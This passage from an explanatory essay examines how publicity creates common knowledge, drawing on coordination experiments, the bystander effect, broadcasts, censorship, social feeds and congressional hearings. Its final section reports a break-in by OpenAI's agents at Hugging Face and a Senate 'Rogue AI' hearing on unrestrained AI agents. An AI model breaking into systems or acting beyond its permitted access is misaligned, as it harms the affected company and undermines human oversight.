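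Devetag and colleagues then tested weaker kinds of knowledge with 90 students in Rome, who played in pairs and changed partners every round. After three rounds, some students began to see an on-screen suggestion to pick 7, with no sign that anyone else had seen it. Others saw the same suggestion, had to send it on to their partner, and received a notice that the partner had read it. A third group heard the experimenter read the suggestion aloud. The remaining students received no advice.

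| How students received the suggestion | Number of students | Pairs in which both picked 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 16 | 13.8% |
| On their own screen | 30 | 27.3% |
| Exchanged with their partner | 26 | 52% |
| Read aloud to everyone | 18 | 28.8% |

The announcement did about as well as the private suggestion, and exchanging messages did much better than either. The researchers had expected the announcement to work best.

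Part of the explanation may be that the messages appeared before every round, while the experimenter read the announcement only once. Devetag and colleagues reply that students who received the messages were already more likely to pick 7 in the first round after the advice, when 80 percent of them did so, compared with 60 percent of those who had heard the announcement. But those percentages represent roughly 21 of 26 students and 11 of 18, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The difference over all ten rounds is harder to attribute to chance, although the same few students made every choice, so their decisions weren't independent.

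A student who received the suggestion from her partner might also take it as a sign that the partner meant to follow it, even though the software made everyone press "send". An experimenter reading the suggestion to the room showed everyone that the others had heard it, but not that any of them agreed. The exchange of messages resembles the nods and replies that Nagel thinks build common knowledge in conversation.

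The students' forecasts suggest another reason the announcement added so little. Before the fourth round, each student predicted the average number everyone would pick. Those who had seen the suggestion on their own screens predicted 5.5 on average, compared with 5.9 after the announcement and 4.6 without advice. Devetag and colleagues infer that students with private suggestions assumed everyone else had received one too. If so, they already treated the message as public. Thomas's messenger had made his listeners wonder whether their partners knew, so a loudspeaker could add much more. Publicity should make the most difference when people seriously doubt that the message has reached others.

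### When one helper is enough

In all these games, each player wants to act only if others do too. Publicity can have the opposite effect when a task needs just one volunteer. If someone collapses in the street, each bystander may want an ambulance to come but prefer that somebody else call one. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

A bystander's decision whether to call for help differs from a coordination problem because she becomes less willing to act when she expects others to. It isn't quite a free-rider problem either, since she would rather call than leave the person lying there. The smoke-filled room experiment had a similar structure, because one report would have been enough.

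Suppose each bystander gains 4 points if anyone calls for help, and a caller loses 1 point. A bystander should call if the chance that nobody else will is more than one quarter, and should leave it to others if the chance is less. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to call, that chance is exactly one quarter. The table shows the results for a pair and for a group of five.

| Number of bystanders | Chance that each one calls | Chance that nobody calls |
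|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |

With these numbers, a person in trouble is worse off with five well-informed bystanders than with two. According to an article in Behavioral Scientist, this reasoning assumes common knowledge. Each bystander holds back because she knows that the others know help is needed and are making the same calculation.

*Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments that tested this. Participants in groups of two or five decided whether to help a fictional person who needed at least one volunteer. The researchers varied what each participant knew about the others' knowledge.

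People's willingness to help rose and fell as the experimenters added levels of knowledge about what others knew. If John, a bystander, thinks that only he knows about the problem, he has to help. If he learns that another bystander, Michael, also knows but believes himself to be the only one, John can leave it to Michael. But if Michael has found out that John knows, and thinks John doesn't realise that Michael knows, Michael will expect John to help. If John realises this, he has to help after all. People's choices followed this pattern, so they weren't simply feeling less responsible as more people found out.

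When everyone had common knowledge, participants were less likely to help in groups of five than in pairs. This is the classic bystander effect, and it arose even though everyone knew help was needed. A loudspeaker announcement that helps butchers and bakers coordinate could therefore leave five bystanders waiting for each other to act. Predicting whether publicity will produce action requires knowing how many people the action needs.

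### A soap opera in a Mexican town

Eric Arias tested the effect of publicity outside the laboratory in 2013, in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. Kumar describes in *Brief 57* how Arias worked with a local organisation on an hour-long audio drama that discouraged violence against women. In it, a loving husband gradually becomes violent, and the characters say that the people of Quialana believe beating women is wrong.

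Domestic violence can be a coordination problem too, though less obviously than a protest. A neighbour may be more willing to step in or call the police if she expects others to back her up. A violent man may also care whether people who find out will treat what he did as a crime.

The town hall had a loudspeaker that reached only part of the town, because steep slopes blocked the sound elsewhere. Arias played the drama over it one Saturday evening and invited some households within earshot to listen together in a cafeteria next to the town hall. He gave some households beyond the loudspeaker's reach a CD of the drama. The staff who delivered the CDs kept other copies out of sight and hinted that each family was getting an exclusive preview. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

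The CDs had no detectable effect compared with receiving nothing. But people whose households Arias had invited to the meeting scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than the CD listeners on an index of rejecting violence and supporting equality. They were 20 percentage points more likely both to sign a petition for a women's support group and to say they would intervene or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife. They were also much more likely to think that the rest of the town saw the violence as a serious problem.

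Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria, although many others could hear the drama from home. Every household with a CD returned a short questionnaire that checked whether someone had listened. The drama therefore didn't seem to affect the families most certain to have heard it. They had also heard its claim about what people in Quialana believed, but they had no reason to think their neighbours had heard it too. Still, with 340 people in four groups, the survey could have missed a small effect.

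Arias randomly chose which households to invite to the meeting within the loudspeaker's area, and which to give CDs outside it. The comparisons between the meeting and the loudspeaker alone, and between CDs and no drama, are therefore proper experiments. But he couldn't randomly choose who lived within earshot, because that depended on the hills, so he had to compare public with private listening using people in different parts of town. If families near the town hall were already more willing to speak up about violence, that difference would have looked like an effect of publicity.

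He found that the two areas were similar in a national housing survey, and got similar results when he looked only at homes within 300 metres of the town hall. These checks help, but the survey didn't measure what people thought about domestic violence. Some of the effect may also have come from conversation, because neighbours who had all heard the drama could talk about it afterwards, whereas a family with a CD had nobody else to discuss it with.

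It is also unclear whether people had to meet. Those who lived within earshot but were not invited changed in the same direction as those who were. Kumar concludes that the meeting added nothing, but Arias's evidence of changes in attitudes and actions was stronger for the invited households. The broadcast may have been enough to change what people thought their neighbours believed, and the meeting may have given them more confidence to act on it.

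The public versions also made people more pessimistic. Those invited to the meeting were more likely than CD listeners to expect the next generation of men to keep abusing women. Arias suggests that the drama may have made people more aware of how common the violence was, or that people may have expected some men to react violently when more women spoke out. The drama also didn't show listeners what they could do about the problem.

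## How common knowledge fails to form

Most of a country can watch the same broadcast on the same evening and still be no better at predicting one another. Viewers may disagree about what it meant or be unsure what anyone should do about it. Someone may want to stop them from discussing it. A person who sees a message on her phone may not know who else has seen it.

### One broadcast, several readings

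In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran a television commercial now known as "Daisy". A girl counts a daisy's petals, her counting turns into the countdown to a nuclear explosion, and a call to vote for Johnson appears on screen. Nobody in it mentions his opponent, Barry Goldwater, who had said he supported the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Tony Schwartz, who made the commercial, wrote that the mistrust of Goldwater was "in the people who viewed the commercial".

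Chwe thinks the broadcast created common knowledge because a viewer who found herself worrying about Goldwater would realise that other people must be having the same reaction. For this, she needed to know that others were watching and to guess correctly how they would understand what they saw.

Goldwater's own party probably made that guess easier. Many Republicans protested that the commercial portrayed him as trigger-happy, so anyone who had missed the point learned how others had taken it. But the evidence that "Daisy" worked comes largely from Schwartz, who had a strong motive to judge it favorably. Johnson won by a wide margin, and nobody knows how much the commercial contributed.

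Chwe suggests that a single bold image is easier for viewers to interpret in the same way. He compares the advertisements for two 1975 films. The one for *Jaws* showed a huge shark about to eat a swimmer, while the one for *Nashville* showed its 24 characters spread across the back of a denim jacket. *Nashville* did relatively badly despite excellent reviews. A shark film may also be easier to sell than an ensemble drama, so the comparison illustrates his idea but doesn't test it.

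A much larger test came on 20 November 1983, when the ABC network showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, including more than half of all American adults. About 46 percent of homes with a television tuned in, as did 62 percent of homes with a set switched on at the time. Because the press had covered the film for weeks, viewers knew that many others would be watching.

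Both sides of the nuclear weapons debate expected the film to move people. Campaigners for a freeze on building more weapons organised viewing parties, and more than 500 people came to a vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, the town destroyed in the film. Conservatives who supported deterrence, the policy of keeping an arsenal so large that nobody would dare attack, predicted public hysteria.

Neither side got what it expected. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports telephone surveys of random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. Views on armaments and nuclear war hardly changed. The researchers also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new surge of activism. The one surprise was that support rose for President Reagan, who was building up the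 arsenal.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, people had nuclear war on their minds more, and more of them, especially viewers, said they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. But people also felt less able to make a difference. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, which suggests that the controversy around the film had its own effect. Other news that month could also have reached these people, which makes the film's effect harder to isolate.

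Opinions about policy are not the best evidence of common knowledge. By 1982, polls had found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of a freeze, so the film had few opponents left to convert. It might have made supporters more confident that others would act with them, but the drop in people's sense of their own power suggests it didn't. About as many Americans also doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze, and an American broadcast, however public, was unlikely to reassure them about that.

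Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme followed during the broadcast. The Levys, who supported deterrence, thought the film was propaganda meant to stop Americans defending themselves. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it was a slap in the face for the complacent. Both families saw the film as an argument against deterrence, but they disagreed about whether the argument was any good.

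The government offered another reading of *The Day After*. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC straight after the film and said its message was that nuclear war was unacceptable, which had been the basis of American policy for decades. Two days later Reagan said the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". The children with muddy foreheads learned a great deal from hearing what they already knew, but they could all count on one another to draw the same conclusion. Someone who knew that 100 million others had seen the film couldn't tell whether those viewers now wanted fewer missiles or were glad the country had them.

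People who watch the same broadcast can disagree about what it showed. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of network news about the 1982 massacre in two Beirut refugee camps, which had raised the question of Israel's responsibility. Most watched together in groups of 6 to 12, which usually included pro-Israeli, pro-Arab and neutral students. The students then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour).

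| | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the coverage (5 = fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that seemed favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that seemed unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The bottom row matters most here because it records higher-order beliefs. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students who had just watched the same programme together expected it to affect everyone else in very different ways, so at least one group was badly wrong about the audience.

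Students with strong views on the Middle East aren't typical viewers, however. In a telephone survey before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found that 66 percent of voters thought the media had been fair. When they then asked supporters of the two main candidates to rate particular articles, the supporters showed no general tendency to see hostile bias. The researchers chose the massacre because they wanted an issue that aroused fiercer feelings.

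American politics now offers many examples of people watching the same event and seeing it differently. *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* reports that Trump voters noticed more negative tactics in a video of protests than other viewers of the same footage did. After the presidential debate of September 2024, 96 percent of Kamala Harris's supporters who had watched thought she had done better, while only 69 percent of Donald Trump's thought he had, according to SSRS's *CNN Flash Poll Majority of Debate Watchers Say Harris Outperformed Trump Onstage*. So party loyalty affected what people saw, but nearly a third of Trump's supporters still didn't say he had done better.

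In January 2026 a federal Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and videos of the shooting spread quickly. Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Think Fatal Shooting of Minneapolis Woman by ICE Agent* (2026) found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to have seen one. The last column below multiplies the previous two to estimate the chance that another voter in the group had seen a video and held the group's most common view, assuming these were unrelated.

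| Group | Most common view | Had seen a video | Held that view | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Not justified | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| Republicans | Justified | 83% | 77% | 64% |
| All registered voters | Not justified | 82% | 53% | 43% |

A video that divides a country can still help each side act together. In the email game, Lizzi needed to be 60 percent confident that Joanna would go out. If voters had the same payoffs and everyone who shared a view was ready to act on it, a Democrat could rely on another Democrat and a Republican on another Republican, but neither could rely on a voter picked at random.

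Republicans and Democrats remained far apart in their views of the Minneapolis ICE shooting even after watching video of it. YouGov's *How watching video of the Minneapolis ICE shooting affects Americans' polarized views* (2026) describes a survey that offered a random half of respondents two short videos before they answered. Among Republicans, 24 percent of those who watched said the shooting was not justified, compared with 16 percent of those who weren't offered the videos. Democrats who watched were more likely to say that Good, the woman who was shot, had not followed the agents' orders (47 percent against 27). Some of these differences may arise because the comparison left out people who were offered the videos but refused to watch.

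Some videos divide people less evenly. When Quinnipiac University (2026) polled voters again in early February, after another shooting in Minneapolis, 62 percent thought the shooting was not justified and 22 percent thought it was.

### What does a fire alarm tell people?

People can also agree that something serious has happened and still not know what it means for them. Grace (2021) makes this point against Yudkowsky's claim that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge, and asks what exactly becomes common knowledge.

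A fire alarm can't usually create common knowledge that there is a fire, because by Yudkowsky's own account most alarms are false. Perhaps it only creates common knowledge that it is ringing. The ringing becomes common knowledge more easily than smoke does, since anyone who can hear it can assume that the others hear it too. But everyone still has to decide how worried to be, and can look foolish by being too worried, just as they could with smoke.

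Grace argues that a fire alarm can hardly create common knowledge of a specific small risk, such as 1 percent, because people have no idea how likely a fire is when an alarm rings. She agrees that such common knowledge could in theory get people to leave. Someone might leave over a 1 percent risk that everybody acknowledges, yet stay when they privately think the risk is 5 percent, if their friends might think they were fleeing a risk of 0.01 percent.

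The remaining possibility, and the closest to Yudkowsky's meaning, is that the alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Grace doesn't see how everyone would have come to agree on that. She adds that people often ignore alarms. If they know this about each other, nobody who hears one can be sure the others will think it reasonable to leave.

As evidence, Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment in which a fire alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do, then readily followed a person in a vest. Grace also collected tweets, mostly from one month, about people ignoring alarms in places such as Newark Airport and a hospital. She mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten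 people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals before leaving.

None of this is strong evidence about how often alarms fail, because people who leave when the bell rings rarely tweet about it, and Grace allows that the alarm at Woolworths may have come too late. In the rerun, the actors were also a public signal, since they showed the participant that nobody else was leaving, which would make leaving embarrassing.

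Her argument from ignored alarms is also too strong. It shows that a bell can't create strict common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, but common p-belief may be enough. If the payoffs are those of the email game, with embarrassment as the penalty for leaving alone, each of two colleagues should leave if she is at least 60 percent confident that the other will. Both would therefore leave for an alarm that people ignore one time in ten, but not for one that people ignore nine times in ten.

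On this view, the same bell should get people to leave some buildings but not others, depending on what people there expect of one another. That roughly matches Grace's experience, since she has mostly seen people leave in schools and dormitories, where somebody in charge will be annoyed with anyone who stays. She explains this differently, saying that people there obey authority and no longer need to worry about seeming afraid. But a rule that everyone must leave also gives each person reason to expect the others to leave, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart by watching dormitories.

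Grace's best guess is that alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, especially if they are asleep. This doesn't depend on common knowledge, since it works equally well on someone who lives alone. An experiment could test some of this by filling a room with smoke around groups of participants, without actors, and varying whether they hear an alarm and whether they have practised a drill. If the alarm helped only the groups that had practised, hearing it together would not be enough without an agreed response.

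When a fire killed more than 160 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in 1977, the staff had no evacuation plan that gave each of them a job, according to an analysis Chwe cites. Waiters and waitresses fell back on the only division of labour they all knew, making sure that the parties they were serving got out, but not necessarily customers elsewhere in the building.

Grace raises a similar problem with the bombing of Hiroshima. The bombing seemed a natural moment for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously together, but it wasn't clear what the equivalent of evacuating would be. Three days later, Japan had not surrendered, and the United States bombed Nagasaki.

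She concludes that a fire alarm is something people build after agreeing on what it means. She doubts that a technical advance can do the same job, because any advance will worry some people and not others. She thinks the news that Stephen Hawking considered AI a problem was more like an alarm than the victories of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Hawking took responsibility for the judgement, so other people could repeat it with less risk of looking silly.

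### Keeping people from comparing notes

A government that fears protests has a reason to keep people unsure of what others think. Egypt's government did this when it gradually shrank loaves of bread instead of raising the price. A price rise takes effect on a particular day, so people can react to it together, but a gradual change in size has no such day. Anyone who noticed the smaller loaves would have had to bring them up with neighbours who might not have noticed.

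The case shows how a government can withhold publicity, but not how much difference withholding it made. Fewer people may have noticed a smaller loaf than would have noticed a higher price, and those who did may have minded it less.

Chwe's most vivid example involves only two people. In Richard Wright's 1945 autobiographical novel *Black Boy*, a white foreman tells Wright that Harrison, another Black employee, is waiting for him with a knife. The foreman had told Harrison the same thing about Wright. Neither man was angry, but each wanted to be peaceful only if the other was. When Wright offered to talk to Harrison, the foreman told him to leave that to the white men. Wright went anyway and found Harrison in the basement with an open knife in his pocket. The two had to speak to each other because privately assuring Harrison that Wright wasn't angry might not have been enough. Harrison could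 still have wondered whether Wright knew that Harrison wasn't angry either.

People also avoid common knowledge out of tact. A hotel butler who walks in on a naked woman may say loudly, "Pardon me, sir." She can then believe, or at least pretend to believe, that he saw nothing. Chwe also quotes an account of a lesbian accountant whose colleagues all knew she was gay. When the firm went to the theatre, she took the arm of a male escort and her partner stayed at home, so that everyone could carry on as if nobody knew.

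Innuendo works in much the same way. The speaker says something with an innocent meaning as well as the intended one, like Michael's invitation to see the view from his balcony. The listener may understand, but she can act as though she hasn't, and he can deny that he meant it. This is harmless enough between two people after dinner, but a manager can exploit it by taking ten employees aside, one at a time, and remarking that people who complain tend not to do well there. Each employee gets the message but can't be sure that the others heard it or took it as a threat, which makes it harder for them to object together.

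A hint to a large audience can still create common knowledge. The makers of the "Daisy" commercial could truthfully say that they had never mentioned Goldwater, but the public argument about it left little doubt about how people took it. The meaning of a coded message can also be common knowledge in one group while another group hears the message and misses the meaning. Enslaved people in the United States sang openly about "Canaan", meaning the North and freedom, and their owners took the song for a hymn. The owners did understand the danger of meetings, and banned gatherings of five or more slaves without a white observer.

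Chwe argues that censors generally crack down hardest on public communication, such as mass meetings, publications, flags and even graffiti. A slogan on a wall contains very little information, but everyone who walks past it knows that other people on the street have read it too.

The best-known evidence on what censors remove comes from China. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the government could find and delete them, then checked which ones disappeared. They found that posts that harshly criticized the state, its leaders and its policies were no more likely to be deleted than posts that didn't. The censors targeted posts that might lead people to act together. When the police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts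 about him surged and so did deletions, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*. During another surge of posts, the rate of censorship stayed about the same.

This is evidence that governments see protest as a coordination problem. It is weaker evidence that they fear publicity, because King and colleagues compared posts on different subjects, all of them public. To test Chwe's claim directly, researchers would have to compare what happens to the same words in a public post and in a private message.

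Censors' tolerance of criticism is a little awkward for Chwe's account. If thousands of people read a bitter complaint about an official, and can see that others are reading it, their anger should be on its way to becoming common knowledge, so censors would seem to have a reason to delete the complaint. One possible explanation is that people can share anger without knowing when or where to gather. In Leipzig, the Monday prayers gave people a time and a place. Censors who delete anything that might serve as an occasion for protest keep people from finding a time to meet, even if they leave up the complaints that let people see they agree.

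Not everyone accepts that collective action is the censors' main concern. *Dilemma of Criticism* also describes a rival view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined the collective action finding. Governments sometimes ask the public to comment on a policy, which complicates any such study because criticism that officials invite is a poor guide to how much they would otherwise allow.

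### Feeds and view counts

Audience members can also be left unaware of what the others are seeing without anyone intending it. In 1995 New York's Metropolitan Opera began providing translations during performances. Other theatres projected them above the stage, but the Met gave each audience member a small screen that they could turn on or off. A reviewer liked the screens because the translations didn't "become part of the performance's public discourse". Chwe points out that someone reading their screen couldn't tell who else was reading, even if nearly everybody was.

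A personalised feed goes further, because software picks different items for each user, based largely on what she has looked at before. Two people on the same sofa may see entirely different news. The political scientist Benedict Anderson described how a newspaper reader sees other people reading exact copies of his paper on the subway and at the barber's. A passenger today sees only the backs of other people's phones, so she can't tell whether they are reading the same news. Joseph Turow, who studies advertising, wrote in 1997 that the shift from mass to niche marketing was producing "the electronic equivalents of gated communities".

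Broadcasts other than the Super Bowl still draw big audiences, but smaller ones than before. The debate between Harris and Trump in September 2024 had 67.1 million viewers on 17 networks, according to ABC News' *More than 67 million people watched Donald Trump and Kamala Harris debate*. Trump's first debate with Joe Biden in 2020 had 73.1 million, and his first with Hillary Clinton in 2016 had a record 84 million. *The Day After* had about 100 million on a single network, when the country had roughly 100 million fewer people. The decline isn't steady, since the debate between Biden and Trump in June 2024 drew only 51.3 million. Audience size also depends a lot on who takes part.

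A split audience can still be very large. Within days of the Minneapolis shooting, 82 percent of voters told Quinnipiac University that they had seen video of it, compared with the 46 percent of homes that tuned in to *The Day After*. But people watched the shooting video in their own feeds, without a shared evening when everybody knew that everybody was watching. A video that popular probably becomes common knowledge anyway, because people hear about it from many sources. The loss of a shared schedule should matter more for a video that reaches a tenth of the country.

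Websites partly make up for this by showing how many people have seen something. Publishers have long done the same. Chwe notes that when a paperback has "Over 5 million copies sold" on its cover, the reader learns about the other readers as part of the text.

But a view count doesn't show who watched. Suppose a video has had 5 million views, each by a different person, in a country of 250 million adults. If the viewers are spread evenly, there is a 2 percent chance that any given neighbour has seen it. If they all belong to a movement with 10 million members, there is a 50 percent chance that any given fellow member has seen it, and no chance that anyone else has. The counter shows 5 million in both cases. In practice, the count may also include repeat views and views by automated accounts.

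Later viewers also learn more from the counter than earlier ones do. Say Ana watches the video on Monday, when it has 2,000 views, and Bea watches it on Wednesday, when it has 5 million. Bea can see that many others have watched it. Ana won't know this unless she checks the counter again, and Bea doesn't know whether she has. Ruth and Tom were in the same position on the bus when Tom had his back turned.

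A list of trending topics can do more to create common knowledge than a personalized feed, if every user gets the same list. Anyone who sees an item there can assume that others have seen it in the same place that day. If software tailors the list to each user, they can no longer assume this. Reposts and replies reach fewer people but show more about who has seen what. When someone reposts a video, her followers learn that she has seen it, and those who reply can see one another's replies. A dozen friends who have all replied in the same thread are probably surer that the others have seen the video than they would be from a view count of 10 million.

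YouGov's experiment varied whether people saw the Minneapolis videos, so it measured the effect of the content. To measure the effect of publicity, researchers could show everyone the same video and vary only the view count shown underneath. They would then need to ask people what they thought and how many others they expected to act.

An opinion poll can supply some of the information the counter leaves out. Anyone who read Quinnipiac's results in January learned that four in five voters in each party had seen the shooting, and that the two parties had drawn opposite conclusions from it.

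## Hearings and summits on AI

Legislators and governments can bring people into one room, question them in front of cameras and publish the answers. Four questions help judge whether this creates common knowledge that people can act on. Did the relevant audience see the event? Did its members know the others had seen it? Did they understand it the same way, and know that they did? Was there something each would do only if enough others did it too?

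Two older American hearings, on Watergate and on climate change, are useful comparisons because pollsters measured public opinion around the time of each and the hearings' consequences are now clear.

### Watergate and the summer of 1988

In May 1973 a Senate committee began hearings on Watergate. People working for President Nixon's re-election had burgled the Democratic Party's offices and then tried to cover it up. The three big networks showed the hearings live, at first all together and later in turns, and public television repeated each day's session in the evening. Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans watched some of the hearings live, and 21 percent watched ten hours or more. A viewer could safely assume that most of her neighbours had seen some of them too.

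The hearings' effect on opinion is harder to determine. Nixon's approval rating fell from about 68 percent in January to about 45 percent in mid-May and 31 percent in early August. Most of the fall came before the hearings had properly started, while newspapers were exposing the cover-up and Nixon's closest aides were resigning. Food prices were also rising fast that year. Even in August, only about a quarter of Americans wanted him removed from office.

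The hearings did give people something specific to demand. On 16 July, a former White House aide, Alexander Butterfield, told the committee on live television that Nixon secretly recorded his conversations. Until then, the case had largely been one man's word against another's. Now everyone who wanted the truth could ask for the tapes and knew that others would too. The special prosecutor demanded them, and when Nixon had him fired in October, angry telegrams flooded into Congress.

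Republican senators also faced a coordination problem. A lone senator who turned against Nixon risked punishment from the party's voters, but a large group could do so fairly safely. In August 1974, two days after the White House released a tape of Nixon approving the cover-up, Barry Goldwater and two other Republican leaders told him he had far fewer than the 34 votes he needed to survive a Senate trial. Nixon announced his resignation the next day. The televised hearings had ended months earlier. They had helped lead to the tape's release, but the tape was damning enough that it could have persuaded many senators separately, so the outcome doesn't show how much the publicity mattered compared with the evidence.

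James Hansen's testimony on climate change comes closer to separating the two. On 23 June 1988 Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a Senate committee he was 99 percent sure that the planet's warming was not a natural fluctuation. The day was very hot, during a severe drought, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. He had given similar testimony to the same committee the previous November, but few people had noticed. Polls suggest that the share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from about four in ten in 1986 to nearly six in ten in September 1988. But the 99 percent figure was new, and the drought would have got people talking about the weather anyway.

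Politicians quickly said they were worried. George Bush, then running for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that year, though they had begun planning it before Hansen spoke. In 1992 they agreed on a climate treaty without binding limits on emissions. Five years later, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that would bind rich countries but not developing ones. Global carbon dioxide emissions have grown by more than half since Hansen testified.

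Cutting emissions is largely a free-rider problem. Each country gains from others' cuts and bears the cost of its own, so governments can all know that the others are worried and still do little. The Senate's vote is harder to classify. Senators said that other countries had to act too, as people in a coordination problem would, but that is also a convenient excuse for a country that doesn't plan to act at all.

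### Sam Altman's request for a licence

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about six months after the company released ChatGPT. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice, reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. Altman told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and proposed an agency to license the most capable AI models. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall representatives of large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

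News organisations around the world covered the hearing, so anyone who worked on AI policy could assume that everyone else in the field knew what Altman had asked for. It was less clear what to do about his request. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, also wanted a new agency, but Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Four months later, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law that included licensing, but Congress didn't pass such a law.

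A licensing law could work even if AI companies face a free-rider problem. The companies wouldn't have to trust each other, because the law would punish any company that broke it. But legislators would have to act together to pass it. A senator may hesitate to defy her party's leaders or a powerful industry for a bill that is going to fail, but be happy to join sixty colleagues in passing it. She therefore needs to know how the others will vote, and most of them were not at the hearing. Those who heard about it learned what Altman wanted, but not how many of their colleagues agreed with him.

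Altman's position also changed. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI. The first hearing had made his earlier view common knowledge among people who followed the subject, but it didn't commit him to keeping it.

### What a closed room can do

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine private meetings on AI. More than sixty senators attended, along with Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and others. Schumer kept reporters out, but told them afterwards that he had asked the guests whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and that every one had raised a hand.

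This was close to ideal for the people in the room, who could all see the hands go up and see each other looking. Because senators vote on bills, a meeting of most of the Senate could in principle give them all the common knowledge they needed. Unlike a television audience, the people in the room could also talk to one another, and perhaps say things they wouldn't have said on camera.

But nearly anyone could raise a hand for the proposition, whether they were an executive who wanted strict licensing or one who wanted light voluntary standards. To find out whether the senators could act together, Schumer would have had to ask how many of them would vote for a particular bill if fifty-nine others did.

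Everyone outside had to rely on his account. Voters could learn that all the hands had gone up, but not who had hesitated or what anyone had said next. Hawley stayed away and objected that senators were taking advice from the biggest companies behind closed doors. The meetings led to a plan that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024. It called for $32 billion a year for AI research and left most decisions about regulation to the Senate's committees.

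Senators have used this format again. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders had invited members of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September 2026. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI; Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on its risks; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A private briefing may be a good way to inform senators who don't want their questions to make the news, but colleagues who stay away can't know what those who attended thought of it.

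### "Rogue AI" in the Senate

Two weeks later, on 30 September, Hawley chaired a public Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI". He had invited Altman, who declined to come, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

In a letter of 9 September, Hawley had also asked OpenAI for written answers to 16 questions about the break-in by 1 October, and accused the company of redacting important details, Deccan Chronicle reported. House Democrats had sent OpenAI 23 questions of their own in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but needed the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it. Written answers may be more accurate than spoken ones, but they are less public, because a company can send them to a committee without anyone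 else knowing when they arrived or who has read them.

The witnesses who did come agreed that the danger was serious. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and told senators that the next ones might be worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting AI systems in charge of building their successors.

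The witnesses proposed different remedies. Hobbhahn asked for independent tests throughout a model's development. Paul Ohm, a law professor, wanted lawmakers to consider making companies liable for serious harm done by their AI agents, even if no one intended it. Kurt Gaudette, from an industrial security firm, asked for better ways to share information about attacks. Congress could adopt all three proposals, but the hearing gave alarmed senators no single measure that each could expect the others to support. People who watched the Watergate hearings could expect one another to support the demand for the tapes.

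The senators disagreed mainly about whether China would limit AI if America did. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried that America would fall behind if China didn't adopt similar limits. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, asked why a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents operate freely in its own economy.

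Ernst's remark could describe either a coordination problem or a free-rider problem. It is a coordination problem if the United States would pause as long as China did too, in which case a credible public promise from China might change her mind. It is a free-rider problem if the United States would rather race ahead even while China paused, and then no promise would be enough. Six days earlier, on a visit to the White House, Xi Jinping had urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Calling for safeguards is much easier than promising to stop, though, and Ernst may have known of Xi's remarks but doubted that he would keep such a promise.

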